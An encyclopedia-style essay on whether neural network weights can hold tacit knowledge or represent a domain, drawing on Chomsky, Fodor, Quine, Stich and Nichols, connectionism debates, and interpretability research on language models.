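# Whether neural network weights can hold tacit knowledge or represent a domain

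## Weights, activations and unspoken knowledge

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers by passing them through layers of simple units. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT are neural networks. They answer questions about geography, grammar or chess, but the file of a trained model contains only long arrays of numbers, with no sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France" among them. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think these numbers contain knowledge of a domain, or represent it, in a form that nobody wrote down and nobody can simply read off. Others think the network only behaves as if it had such knowledge. The dispute is older than language models, because people also have abilities that seem to rest on knowledge they cannot put into words. Much of its vocabulary comes from arguments in the 1960s about how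 speakers know their own language.

### What training fixes and what each input changes

A unit multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. With two inputs, its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Training fixes the weights, w₁ and w₂, which determine how strongly one unit affects another.

In one simple network, two inputs, a and b, feed two middle units, P and Q, which feed one output. P weights a by 1 and b by −1, and Q weights a by −1 and b by 1. Most networks also add a constant to each sum, but here it is zero. Both units replace a negative sum with zero, a common choice for f, so P = max(0, a − b) and Q = max(0, b − a). The output weights P and Q by 1 each, so it equals P + Q.

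| a | b | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values of P and Q are activations, which are the values that units take while the network processes a given input. They differ from row to row, but the six weights stay the same.

A person can choose six weights by hand, but a large network gets its weights through training. A program compares the network's output with the desired output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. The weights then stay fixed until someone retrains or edits the network. An idle network has no activations, so if it retains any knowledge between questions, that knowledge can only be in the weights together with the wiring they belong to.

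Almost all current language models use a design called the transformer. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) follows the input "The Eiffel Tower is in" through such a network. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding layer replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feedforward layer. The attention layer brings information from other tokens into each token's list, so the list for "in" comes to depend on "Eiffel" and "Tower". The feedforward layer reworks each list separately, using the same kind of sums as those for P and Q. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each block also contains normalization, which keeps the numbers in a workable range, and residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer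 and add it to the result. At the end, an output layer turns the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" gets the highest. To produce a longer text, the program appends a token and repeats the process.

In a transformer, the term "embedding" can refer to either weights or activations. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a word's static embedding, which is the same in every sentence, from its contextual embedding, which the network computes for the word in a given sentence. The word "bank" has one static embedding, which is fixed by training along with the other weights. Its contextual embeddings are activations, and they differ between "river bank" and "bank loan". An embedding in RoBERTa-base, a small model by recent standards, has 768 numbers, while the whole model has many millions of weights. So-called "attention weights",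 the scores that set how much one token draws on another, are also activations, because the network computes them afresh for every input.

### Vehicle and content

A vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries a content, as ink carries a sentence. The content is what the vehicle expresses or stands for, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. If a guidebook places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the error is in the content, not the ink. The same content can have very different vehicles, since a printed line, a spoken remark and a pin on a map can all place the tower in Paris. The absence of sentences from a model's file therefore shows only that any vehicles in it do not look like sentences, not that the contents are absent.

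A vehicle need not be a single unit either. In the small network above, neither P nor Q alone represents the gap between a and b. When P is 0, the gap could be 0, 5 or 500, and only P and Q together determine it. Larger networks use distributed representation, in which a pattern across many units carries the content and each unit takes part in many patterns. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, contrast this with the idea, now largely abandoned in neuroscience, of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only at the thought of one's grandmother. They also describe superposition, in which overlapping patterns let a network encode more features than it has units, though the patterns then interfere with each other somewhat.

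Researchers can't find such contents by looking at the numbers directly, so they train probes, which are small classifiers that read a given piece of information from a network's activations. To find out whether a model registers that a noun is plural, a researcher runs many sentences through it, records the activations, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner illustrate the difference with an analogy. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, a clever enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A probe can also rely on accidental correlations in its training sentences.

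Testing for use requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing weights or activations to see how the output changes. Suppose someone forces Q to 9 while the small network processes 5 and 2. The output jumps from 3 to 12, but the network gets the next pair right. If they instead set the weight from Q to the output to zero, the network from then on outputs 0 whenever b is the larger number and stays correct for all other pairs. The change to the weight lasts, and the pattern of errors it causes is evidence of what that weight contributed.

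In real networks, the crudest intervention is ablation, in which researchers switch off units and see what gets worse. The results are hard to interpret when representation is distributed, because each unit has many other roles. Activation patching is more targeted. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and swaps in one saved component from the France run. If the output moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carried information the model was using. Researchers can also combine probes with interventions. In a 2018 experiment described in the same survey, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to find activations linked to whether a subject is singular or plural, then altered them, which improved the model's choice of verb forms.

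### Knowledge that speakers cannot state

The idea that someone could know a body of rules without being able to state them entered cognitive science through linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky described a generative grammar as a system of rules that explicitly assigns structures to sentences, and held that every speaker of a language has internalized one. On his account, speakers need not be aware of the rules and may be unable to become aware of them, and their reports about their own language can be mistaken.

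Chomsky's best example of tacit knowledge starts from two sentences that look alike, "I persuaded John to leave" and "I expected John to leave". "I expected a specialist to examine John" is true exactly when "I expected John to be examined by a specialist" is true. But "I persuaded a specialist to examine John" and "I persuaded John to be examined by a specialist" differ in meaning, because the speaker persuaded the specialist in the first and John in the second. English speakers can see that the two verbs behave differently once they compare the sentences. Yet Chomsky had found no English grammar that pointed out the difference, and his own earlier sketches had missed it too. He called what lies behind such judgements tacit knowledge.

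Chomsky separated this knowledge, or competence, from performance, the use of language in actual situations. Most listeners cannot follow a phrase such as "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". On his account the phrase breaks no rule of grammar and only overloads memory, so a failure in behaviour does not prove that the knowledge is missing. He also insisted that a grammar describes what a speaker knows but is not a model of the speaker, because it leaves open how the speaker uses that knowledge. Elsewhere in the book, though, he says that any child who masters a language has an "internal representation" of its rules. Many readers take him to mean that mental representations encode the principles of grammar, a reading that The Brains Blog's *Psychosyntax* describes as common and natural, though contested.

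The philosopher Jerry Fodor extended the idea from grammar to skills in general in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968). He explains how people tie their shoes with a deliberately comic picture of a little man in the head who keeps a library. The little man fetches the volume on shoe-tying, reads the instruction to take the left end of the lace, and pushes a button that makes the left hand grasp it. Because grasping a lace is itself complicated, he can call a foreman, whose labourers do jobs as small as flexing a finger. An obvious objection is that a little man who can tie shoes explains nothing. Fodor replies that the instructions provide the explanation, and that the little man stands in for psychological faculties that no theory could yet specify.

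According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, Fodor uses machine simulation to argue that a person can tacitly know instructions they cannot recite. Suppose an optimal simulation of someone's behaviour works by running through a certain sequence of operations. Since like effects have like causes, the person's behaviour presumably comes from the same sequence. The sequence is the answer to the question "How do you do that?", so the person tacitly knows the answer.

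Fodor's principle is weakest where it infers causes from effects. A cyclist who rounds a corner moves as certain equations of physics describe, but she need not know the equations to keep her balance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also recounts an example from Quine that is harder to dismiss. The boys in one Danish school learn English from an old Latin-style grammar, and those in another learn it from a modern one, but the two grammars allow exactly the same sentences. All the boys end up speaking alike, so both sets of rules fit everything they say, even though each set guides only the boys who learned it. A machine that simulated the boys perfectly would match both groups equally well, whichever grammar it ran on, so Fodor's principle needs further evidence about the speaker's internal processes.

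Fodor's strategy nevertheless became widely used. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, call it the dominant way to explain a cognitive ability and credit him with perhaps its earliest philosophical account.

### Between behaviour and a stored statement

Language models show something like a speaker's difficulty in stating what they know, and linguists can measure it. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether models grasp how stress changes what a sentence conveys. If a pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else, then "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" is right and "Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar" is wrong. He tested seventeen models on 282 such pairs, both by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the two sentences and by asking it outright for a judgement. Every model beat chance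 when he compared probabilities. This held even when he marked the stress with random strings of symbols instead of capitals or italics, so what the models had learned didn't depend on familiar typography. The smaller models did significantly worse when he asked outright. Some larger ones did better that way, and the best reached 95.3%.

However, a model's correct answer need not come from whatever produces its probabilities. Song, Hu and Mahowald, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), tested whether a model's stated judgements predict its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model's judgements do. They found no evidence of such privileged access in 21 open models. Pasternak notes that this is a null result and suggests that asking a model for a judgement and measuring its probabilities may test different abilities, roughly comprehension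 and production.

All of this is still evidence from behaviour, so it faces the problem of the Danish schoolboys. For single digits, a table of a hundred entries would give the same outputs as the small network with P and Q. So would a program that fetches the written rule "subtract the smaller number from the larger" and applies it. That program has explicit knowledge of the rule, meaning knowledge that the system stores as a separate item, retrieves and uses. The table shows mere conformity, meaning that its behaviour matches the rule, whatever produces that behaviour. The network uses the same six weights to produce every output, including outputs for pairs that nobody has tried. It contains neither a statement of the rule nor a hundred separate answers. Training might leave a large network with something close to the table or something close to P and Q, and a test limited to the hundred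 pairs could not distinguish between them.

A system can store a statement of a rule, which is explicit knowledge, or merely behave as if it knew the rule, which is conformity. Whether there is a third case, and whether weights can be an example of it, is an open question. Budding argues that language models can fall between the two, using the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. On that account, a system tacitly knows a rule it nowhere states when a causal structure inside it mirrors the rule's pattern. Davies himself denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge in this sense.

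## Whether stored knowledge must be sentence-like

In 1992, Stich and Nichols considered requiring that stored knowledge consist of sentences or rules, and chose not to. That requirement would rule out knowledge in a neural network's weights, because a trained network's file contains neither. Their subject was folk psychology, the everyday ability to predict and explain what people do by appeal to their beliefs and desires. Supporters of the "theory-theory" hold that people do this by drawing on an internal theory of how minds work, mostly without being aware of it. Supporters of off-line simulation hold that people use their own minds as a model. They feed another person's beliefs and desires into their own decision-making system and, instead of acting on the resulting decision, predict that the other person will make it.

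### Two senses of "theory"

Stich and Nichols found that writers on the subject used "theory" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a theory is a stored body of information made of sentence-like items or rules. In the wide sense, it is any stored body of information about a domain, in whatever form. The difference matters most for connectionist models, which are neural networks built to model a mental ability. Such a model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are often difficult or impossible to translate into sentences or rules. It can therefore contain a theory in the wide sense without containing one in the narrow sense.

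Stich and Nichols regarded the choice between the wide and narrow senses of "theory" as a matter of terminology. They adopted the wide sense because the narrow one can lead to a bad inference. If psychologists discovered that people predict each other's behaviour with something like a neural network, the theory-theory would be false in the narrow sense. But this would not support the simulation theory, because the network would still be a store of information about people.

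The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who defends simulation, objected that nobody can state the laws of folk psychology that people supposedly use. Stich and Nichols replied that nobody has a good grammar for even one natural language, or a good account of the principles behind people's ability to play chess. Some researchers have concluded from such failures that this kind of knowledge does not take the form of rules. Stich and Nichols consider this a disagreement among theory-theorists, and they "take no stand at all" on the question of format. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) also treats the choice between a language-like medium and a connectionist network as an open question within the theory-theory.

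In the wide sense, a theory is any stored body of information about a domain. This definition doesn't show that any particular network has a theory, because that still depends on whether its weights carry information about the domain. A system can also have a theory in this sense without tacitly knowing the rules that describe the domain. For example, a table of a hundred single-digit differences is a wide-sense theory of subtraction, even though nothing in it corresponds to the rule for subtracting.

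### A condition on location

Stich and Nichols set one condition on where the information lies. Their side wins only if people predict behaviour with a tacit theory stored outside the practical reasoning system, the part of the mind that turns beliefs and desires into decisions. Fodor had pointed out to them that theory and simulation can overlap, since he believed that this system itself consults an internal theory of decision. If he is right, a woman who predicts a friend's choice by running her own practical reasoning off-line is both simulating and using a stored theory. Stich and Nichols agreed to count such a case as a win for their opponents. A module that contains no sentences and no rules would meet their condition, provided that ordinary decision-making does not use it.

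This condition serves to settle a particular debate and is not part of the definition of a theory, since on Fodor's view a theory could sit inside the practical reasoning system and still be a theory. For most other domains the condition is irrelevant. Stich and Nichols note that off-line simulation makes no sense as an account of how people judge grammar or predict the path of a projectile, since people have no projectile inside them to run. It also makes no sense as an account of how a network answers questions about geography. The condition would matter only for something like a network that predicted another network's answers by first working out its own.

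Stich and Nichols later revised how they distinguished theory from simulation, but they never narrowed the range of formats that stored knowledge could take. *Second Thoughts on Simulation* (1995) describes folk psychology as an internally represented body of information, "or perhaps mis-information", about psychological processes. This information might take the form of sentences, a connectionist network or mental models, and a single mind may combine formats, with some parts sentence-like and others pictorial. Stich and Nichols also drop any requirement that the information include laws. Knowledge of cooking or good manners probably contains nothing like the laws of physics, and folk psychology may be similar. They regard whether to call such knowledge a theory as a verbal matter, as they do with format.

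A year later, in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues drew the dividing line by whether an ability depends on information about its domain, rather than by location. They count sentences, mental models and the connection strengths of a neural network as possible ways to encode that information. By this standard, some things people call simulations are theories. For example, a computer model that predicts the spread of a forest fire from wind, moisture and tree density relies on stored information about fires.

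Stored information can be a theory of one domain without being a theory of another. Suppose someone wants to predict what Bill Clinton will say when asked for the capital of California. She can recall her own answer and assume that he will give the same one. She is then using a theory of geography, but not a theory of Clinton, because she draws on stored information about state capitals and hardly any about his mind.

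Nichols and colleagues also proposed a test. If an ability depends on stored information, people who lack some of that information should make mistakes, whereas people who simulate should not be affected by what they don't know. One experiment used a finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who sold people lottery tickets and later offered to buy them back. People who had chosen their own ticket asked for significantly more money than people who had been handed one. In the new experiment, subjects watched one of two videotapes that differed only in whether the buyer chose the ticket, and predicted how much the buyer would ask for it. Those who saw the buyer choose did not predict a higher price. A tacit theory that contains nothing about Langer's effect would explain this mistake, whatever format the theory is stored in.

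The test was less decisive than it looked. Jane Heal, a philosopher who defends simulation, pointed out that a person's beliefs can also affect a simulation. For example, someone might correctly simulate a friend turning down a job, then discard the result because another friend expects her to accept it. Stich and Nichols accept this point in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997), but they still think the lottery result is hard for simulation theorists to explain. They repeat both views in *Rethinking Co-cognition* (1998).

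The 1997 paper also drops the idea of two rival camps. A person might simulate what someone else will infer and then use a tacit theory to predict what they will decide, and Stich and Nichols see no useful way to assign such a mixture to either camp. Their 2003 book, *Mindreading*, develops a mixed account in which some abilities rely on rich bodies of information and others on simulation. According to Robins's *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, they still count any internally represented body of psychological information as a theory, without committing to a particular account of mental representation or cognitive architecture.

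### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had already argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that a mind needs representations with constituents. Constituents are parts that are present whenever the whole is, as the word "John" is present in "John loves the girl". They call systems built on such representations classical. An ordinary computer program that stores and rearranges strings of symbols is an example.

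Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from productivity assumes that, without limits on memory and time, a person could think an unlimited number of different thoughts. A finite brain cannot store each thought separately, so it must build thoughts from a finite stock of constituents, using rules it can apply repeatedly. A critic can reject the assumption, since nobody ever thinks more than a finite number of thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn recognized this and put more weight on an argument that does not require an unlimited capacity for thought.

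The argument from systematicity has four steps:

1. Abilities to think come in families. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that both thoughts have the same constituents in different positions, and that the mind works on them according to their structure.
3. Connectionist networks do not have representations with constituents. If a network can represent both situations, that is an accident of its wiring, because someone could just as easily build a network that represents only one.
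4. If someone does build a network with constituents and with processes that respond to them, the network is merely one way to implement a classical system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first step by comparing a native speaker with a tourist who memorizes a phrase book. The tourist can learn to say a sentence without being able to rearrange its words into another one, but native speakers do not have such gaps.

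Even if all four steps are correct, they do not show that everything a mind knows takes the form of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a classical machine need not contain an explicit statement of its rules, because an engineer can build them into the hardware. Only the symbols it works on have to be explicit. In a neural network, the symbols would correspond to activations and the rules to the effects of the weights. Weights could then embody a rule without containing a statement of it, even in a system Fodor and Pylyshyn would accept as classical. Their argument applies more strongly to particular facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because a classical memory stores these as strings of symbols.

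Paul Smolensky answered the third step with a method for giving distributed patterns structure. His *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (1990) represents each item and each role as a list of numbers. To put an item in a role, the network multiplies every number in the item's list by every number in the role's list. It then adds up the results for all the roles.

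For example, let John be (1, 2) and the girl be (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one be (1, −1). John as lover is then (1, 1, 2, 2), and the girl as loved one is (3, −3, 1, −1). Their sum, (4, −2, 3, 1), represents John loving the girl. If the two swap roles, the sum is (4, 2, 3, −1).

The network can recover John from the pattern (4, −2, 3, 1), although none of the four numbers stands for him. To find the lover, it multiplies each pair of numbers by the numbers for that role, adds within the pair and halves the result. The first pair gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which together make (1, 2), the numbers for John. The same procedure identifies the girl as the lover in the second pattern. Any network that can build one pattern in this way can also build the other.

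Tim van Gelder described such cases in general terms in *Compositionality: A Connectionist Variation on a Classical Theme* (1990). A written sentence has concatenative compositionality, because its words are physically present in it. A representation has functional compositionality if there are reliable procedures for building it from its parts and getting the parts back, whether or not the parts are physically present. Logicians use such representations when they encode a formula as a single number and recover its symbols by factoring it. Van Gelder concluded that Fodor and Pylyshyn had shown at most that thought needs compositional structure, which need not be the structure of a sentence.

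Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990) that a constituent can affect what happens next only if it is present. The words of a sentence are present whenever the sentence is, but (1, 2) is not present when (4, −2, 3, 1) is. This objection is less convincing than it sounds, because a researcher could subtract John's contribution, (1, 1, 2, 2), from the pattern and add another person's. If the network then behaved as though that person were the lover, John's contribution would have affected its behavior even though no separate unit carried it.

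Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection is harder to answer. Smolensky shows that a network can be systematic, but he does not explain why any network with a mind like ours would have to be. Someone could build a network that represents only one of the two love affairs. Connectionists can reply that systematicity comes from training rather than from the basic design, but this is plausible only if ordinary training does produce it.

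### What trained networks generalize to

Researchers test this by withholding some combinations of familiar parts during training, then checking whether the network can handle them, an ability called compositional generalization. An early result favoured Fodor and Pylyshyn. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The training data included "jump" only by itself, but combined the few other verbs, such as "walk" and "look", with "twice". The trained networks almost always failed at "jump twice".

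Five years later, Lake and Baroni obtained a very different result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a transformer on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing. It could not succeed by memorizing meanings, so it had to learn to infer them from a few examples and combine them. On instructions made of invented words, it was about as accurate as human participants and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. It still failed when the correct output was longer than any in its training. The training was designed to teach composition, so the result shows that a network can acquire the ability but not that networks usually do.

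Redhardt, Akram and Schug studied more ordinary training in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025). They trained standard networks on families of tasks built from shared components and tested them on new combinations. Larger networks with more data learned to generalize, as long as the training tasks covered enough of the possible combinations. When a network succeeded, a linear probe could decode the task's components from the network's activations.

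They also proved that a standard network can approximate a broad class of such task families with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of components. A table needs an entry for every combination, which means more than a million entries for twenty components that can each be present or absent. The proof doesn't show that training will find suitable weights, but it does show that a network can handle such tasks without being an enormous table.

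In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found that image models learned to handle new combinations of properties when their training data contained more varied combinations, and that more data alone was not enough. Widely used pretrained models had some of the internal structure that supports this ability, but only imperfectly. A native speaker who knows "John loves the girl" can normally produce "the girl loves John" without hearing many more such pairs. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly say that networks approach systematicity by degrees, while their argument concerns minds that have it from the start, though whether human children do is an empirical question.

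These success rates don't show how a network combines the parts. To study the mechanism, Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer on short programs in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025). A program might set one variable to a number, a second variable to the first, and so on for up to four steps, with irrelevant chains mixed in. The network had to give the value of one of the variables. It first guessed numbers at random, then adopted a shortcut that favoured assignments early in the program, and finally learned to follow the chain systematically.

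Interventions on the network's activations showed that it used the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer adds to, as a memory with addresses. Some of its attention heads, which are subunits of the attention layers, moved information from one position to another. The researchers had not designed the network with a separate memory for variables.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could call this an implementation of a classical system, since classical computers have memory with addresses. That may be the right description of the activations, but the trained weights route a value from one variable to the next without containing the instruction "look up the variable on the right and repeat". On this reading, the transformer supports the claim that thinking requires structured representations, and it is also an example of a system that follows a rule without storing a statement of it.

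### Networks without separate beliefs

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that if human memory worked like certain small connectionist networks, there would be no such things as beliefs. Philosophers call the view that beliefs don't exist eliminativism.

The first premise of Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument describes how people ordinarily think about beliefs. A belief has a content, it can cause actions and other beliefs, and a person can gain or lose it more or less by itself. They call this combination propositional modularity. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and also wants to speak to her assistant, and believes she can do each at her office. If she goes to the office, we ordinarily accept that she may have gone only because of the e-mail, even though the other belief and desire would also have been enough.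 That makes sense only if the two beliefs are separate, so that one can cause her to go without the other contributing.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon describe a network, Network A, that does not store information in separate pieces. It has sixteen input units, four middle units and one output unit. Each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, giving 68 weights. They encoded sixteen simple sentences, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs", as strings of ones and zeros, and trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

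Every answer that Network A gives depends on many weights and several middle units, and each weight contributes to many answers. Ramsey, Stich and Garon conclude that no part of the network stores the information that dogs have fur, and that it makes no sense to ask whether this information, rather than the information about cats, caused a particular output. If human memory works this way, nothing in people's heads is separate in the way common sense takes beliefs to be.

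Ramsey, Stich and Garon support the conclusion with a second network, Network B. It has the same layout as Network A, but they trained it on the same sixteen sentences and one more, "fish have eggs". In a list of sentences, the difference would be a single added line, but the weights of the two networks differ throughout. Both networks have learned that dogs have fur, yet they have no particular weight or group of weights in common. Countless other networks could learn the same thing with still other weights. People ordinarily assume that everyone who believes that dogs have fur is alike in a way that helps to explain their behavior. But according to Ramsey, Stich and Garon, these networks have nothing in common that a connectionist theory could describe, apart from their answers.

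Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that beliefs do not exist if the brain works like Network A, but they do not claim that it does. The network's small size also limits what it can show, because sixteen sentences had to pass through four middle units and so had to share them. A network with many more units might store some facts separately, and only experiments on large networks can show to what extent they do.

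In *Connectionist Minds* (1990), Andy Clark challenged the claim that such networks have nothing in common, arguing that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked for the similarity at the wrong level. His evidence came from cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups inputs by how similar their activations are. Researchers had applied it to NETtalk, a network trained to turn written English into speech sounds. Its activations fell into groups that matched familiar distinctions, above all the one between vowels and consonants. When the researchers retrained the network from different random weights, it ended up with very different weights but nearly the same groups. Two networks can therefore share an important feature that comparing their weights one by one would miss.

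This is a good reply to the comparison between Networks A and B, but it does not restore separate beliefs. Clark's groups are groups of activations, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already given two reasons against treating activations as beliefs. First, a person goes on believing that dogs have fur while thinking about something else, whereas an activation pattern disappears when the next input arrives. Second, a person has many beliefs at once, whereas the middle units of a network have only one pattern at a time. Defining a belief as a lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern does not restore separate beliefs either, because in Network A the same weights underlie all of these dispositions. Alice's problem then returns, since nothing determines which disposition was at work and which was idle.

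### A theory without beliefs

Stich thus held, within two years, both that a network may contain a theory and that it may contain no beliefs. These claims are compatible because beliefs and theories have to meet different standards. On Ramsey, Stich and Garon's account, a belief must be a separate item with its own effects. A theory in the wide sense only has to be a stored body of information, even if that information is as thoroughly mixed as it is in Network A.

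Stich also did not think that a tacit theory consists of beliefs, even when its format is sentence-like. In 1978 he introduced the term "subdoxastic" for states that carry information but fall short of belief, such as those behind a speaker's judgements of grammar. In their 1995 paper, Stich and Nichols note that the box labelled "beliefs" in their diagram of the mind should perhaps say "beliefs and subdoxastic states". Some of its contents may be inaccessible to consciousness, and some may be largely cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning. For example, an English speaker may hear the difference between "persuaded" and "expected" but have no opinion about the underlying rule that she could cite in an argument.

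The combination does have a drawback, though, which is that some tacit theories may be neither true nor false. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) argue in *What is folk psychology?* that whether a tacit theory can be true or false depends on how the mind stores it. They extend Fodor's picture of the little man with a library. Sometimes he may need two books, one that states facts about a domain and one that contains rules for using those facts. The book of facts can be mistaken. But if he works only from a book of rules, as he does when he ties shoes, the rules may do the job well or badly without being true or false. Stich and Ravenscroft say the same of a network whose contents nobody can translate into a set of propositions in a unique and well-motivated way. Their distinctions are separate from the one between the two senses of "theory", and every store in the following table is a theory in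 the wide sense.

| What the store contains | Theory in the narrow sense? | True or false? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-like principles, with rules for using them | Yes | The principles are |
| Rules alone | Yes | No |
| A network with one well-motivated translation into propositions | Only if it encodes sentences or rules | Yes |
| A network without such a translation | No | No |

Network A is hard to place in this table. A researcher can test it and list the sentences it accepts. The list is a translation of sorts, although no part of the network corresponds to any one sentence on it. If the list counts as a well-motivated translation, Network A has no beliefs about dogs but is still right or wrong about them. Showing that a network lacks separate parts therefore does not show that it lacks a translation, or vice versa.

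Eliminativists usually argue that beliefs do not exist because folk psychology, the theory that mentions them, is false. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that this argument fails if folk psychology is whatever in people's heads enables them to predict each other, and that turns out to be a network with no translation into sentences. Such a network makes no claims, so it is not false. Eliminativists would instead have to argue against the generalizations that people accept when asked, such as that a person at a bar who wants a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one. The premise about Alice's two beliefs is also a claim about what common sense implies, so the argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon can survive this objection. A network could enable people to predict each other and also be the reason that what they say about beliefs is mistaken.

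It is less clear that Stich and Ravenscroft are right that no network without a unique translation can be true or false. Stich and Nichols allowed in 1995 that a tacit theory might contain misinformation, and they did not exclude connectionist theories. But if such a network cannot get anything wrong, it cannot contain misinformation, and it is doubtful whether it contains any information about its domain.

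A city map can be translated into sentences about distances, directions or which streets meet, and none of these translations is uniquely correct. The map is still inaccurate if it puts a bridge in the wrong place. A store of information can therefore be wrong even if it has no unique translation into sentences. A neural network whose contents have no such translation could misrepresent its domain as a map does, provided that something determines which features of the domain its weights or activations stand for.

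## Tacit knowledge as a causal structure

Tacitly knowing a rule takes more than storing information about its domain, since even a table of single-digit differences stores information about subtraction. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anyone had explained what more it takes when a speaker cannot state the rule. Gareth Evans and Martin Davies later answered that it depends on what causes the speaker's behaviour, so two speakers who behave alike can differ in what they tacitly know.

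### Quine's challenge

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished between rules that fit behaviour and rules that guide it. A rule fits any behaviour it truly describes, as the law of falling bodies fits a falling stone. A rule guides behaviour only if it is among the causes, and Quine added that the person must know the rule and be able to state it. In his example of Danish schoolboys learning English, each of two grammars fits the behaviour of all the boys but guides only half of them. He thought the only rules that guide native speakers are a few they remember from school.

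On Chomsky's account, speakers follow rules they cannot state, so their tacit knowledge falls between fitting rules and being guided by them. Quine accepted that every speaker must have acquired some habit of building sentences from parts, because nobody learns an infinite number of sentences one at a time. But he questioned the claim that speakers unconsciously follow one system of rules rather than another when both allow the same sentences.

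Quine gave the example of a sentence ABC, which one grammar divides into AB and C and another into A and BC. If Chomsky is right, only one of these divisions is correct for a given group of speakers. A linguist could ask the speakers which it is, but Quine pointed out that linguists themselves do not yet understand the question, since nobody has said what makes a division the real one. He left room for a better test, based on how speakers are disposed to behave in observable circumstances. It would have to go beyond their judgements of which sentences are grammatical, because the two grammars agree about those. He suggested that speakers might accept some transformations or inferences and not others.

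King says in *Quine and Chomsky* that most philosophers believe Chomsky answered this challenge, but argues that he did not. Quine's demand seems fair either way. Anyone who credits a speaker with one set of rules rather than an equivalent set should be able to say what the difference is and how to detect it.

### A language of a hundred sentences

Evans tried to meet this demand in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) with a very small language. It has ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O, which are words used to describe whatever a name refers to. Every sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are a hundred sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means bald, then "Fa" means that John is bald.

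Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, compares two theories of what these sentences mean. One is a list of a hundred axioms, or basic statements, with one for each sentence. The other works word by word and has twenty-one axioms. Ten of them give the person that each name denotes, ten give the condition for each predicate to apply to something, and the last explains how names and predicates combine. The word theory reaches the meaning of "Fa" in four steps:

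1. "a" denotes John.
2. "F" applies to a thing if and only if that thing is bald.
3. A sentence that combines a predicate with a name is true if and only if the predicate applies to what the name denotes.
4. Therefore "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

Similar steps give the other ninety-nine meanings, so the word theory and the list agree about every sentence. Asking a speaker what the sentences mean therefore could never reveal which theory she tacitly knows, which is a small-scale version of Quine's problem.

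Evans answered by treating the theories as descriptions of causes. He takes a speaker's disposition to be an underlying state that produces her behaviour, not merely a pattern in that behaviour. She tacitly knows that "a" denotes John if she has a state with this effect: when she hears "a" combined with any predicate whose condition of application she tacitly knows, she judges that the sentence is true if and only if John meets that condition. Evans defines tacit knowledge of a predicate in the same way, with the roles of name and predicate exchanged. He calls these states tacit knowledge but does not regard them as beliefs.

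A speaker who fits the list, or "list speaker", has a hundred separate states. A "word speaker" has only twenty, one for each word. Two of these states combine to cause her response to each sentence, and each state contributes to her responses to ten sentences.

The two speakers would learn the language differently. Ten sentences can include all twenty words, for example "Fa", "Gb", "Hc" and so on up to "Oj". If the word speaker can tell names from predicates and learns what these ten sentences mean, she will understand the other ninety the first time she hears them. A list speaker who learns the same ten will still have to learn each of the other ninety.

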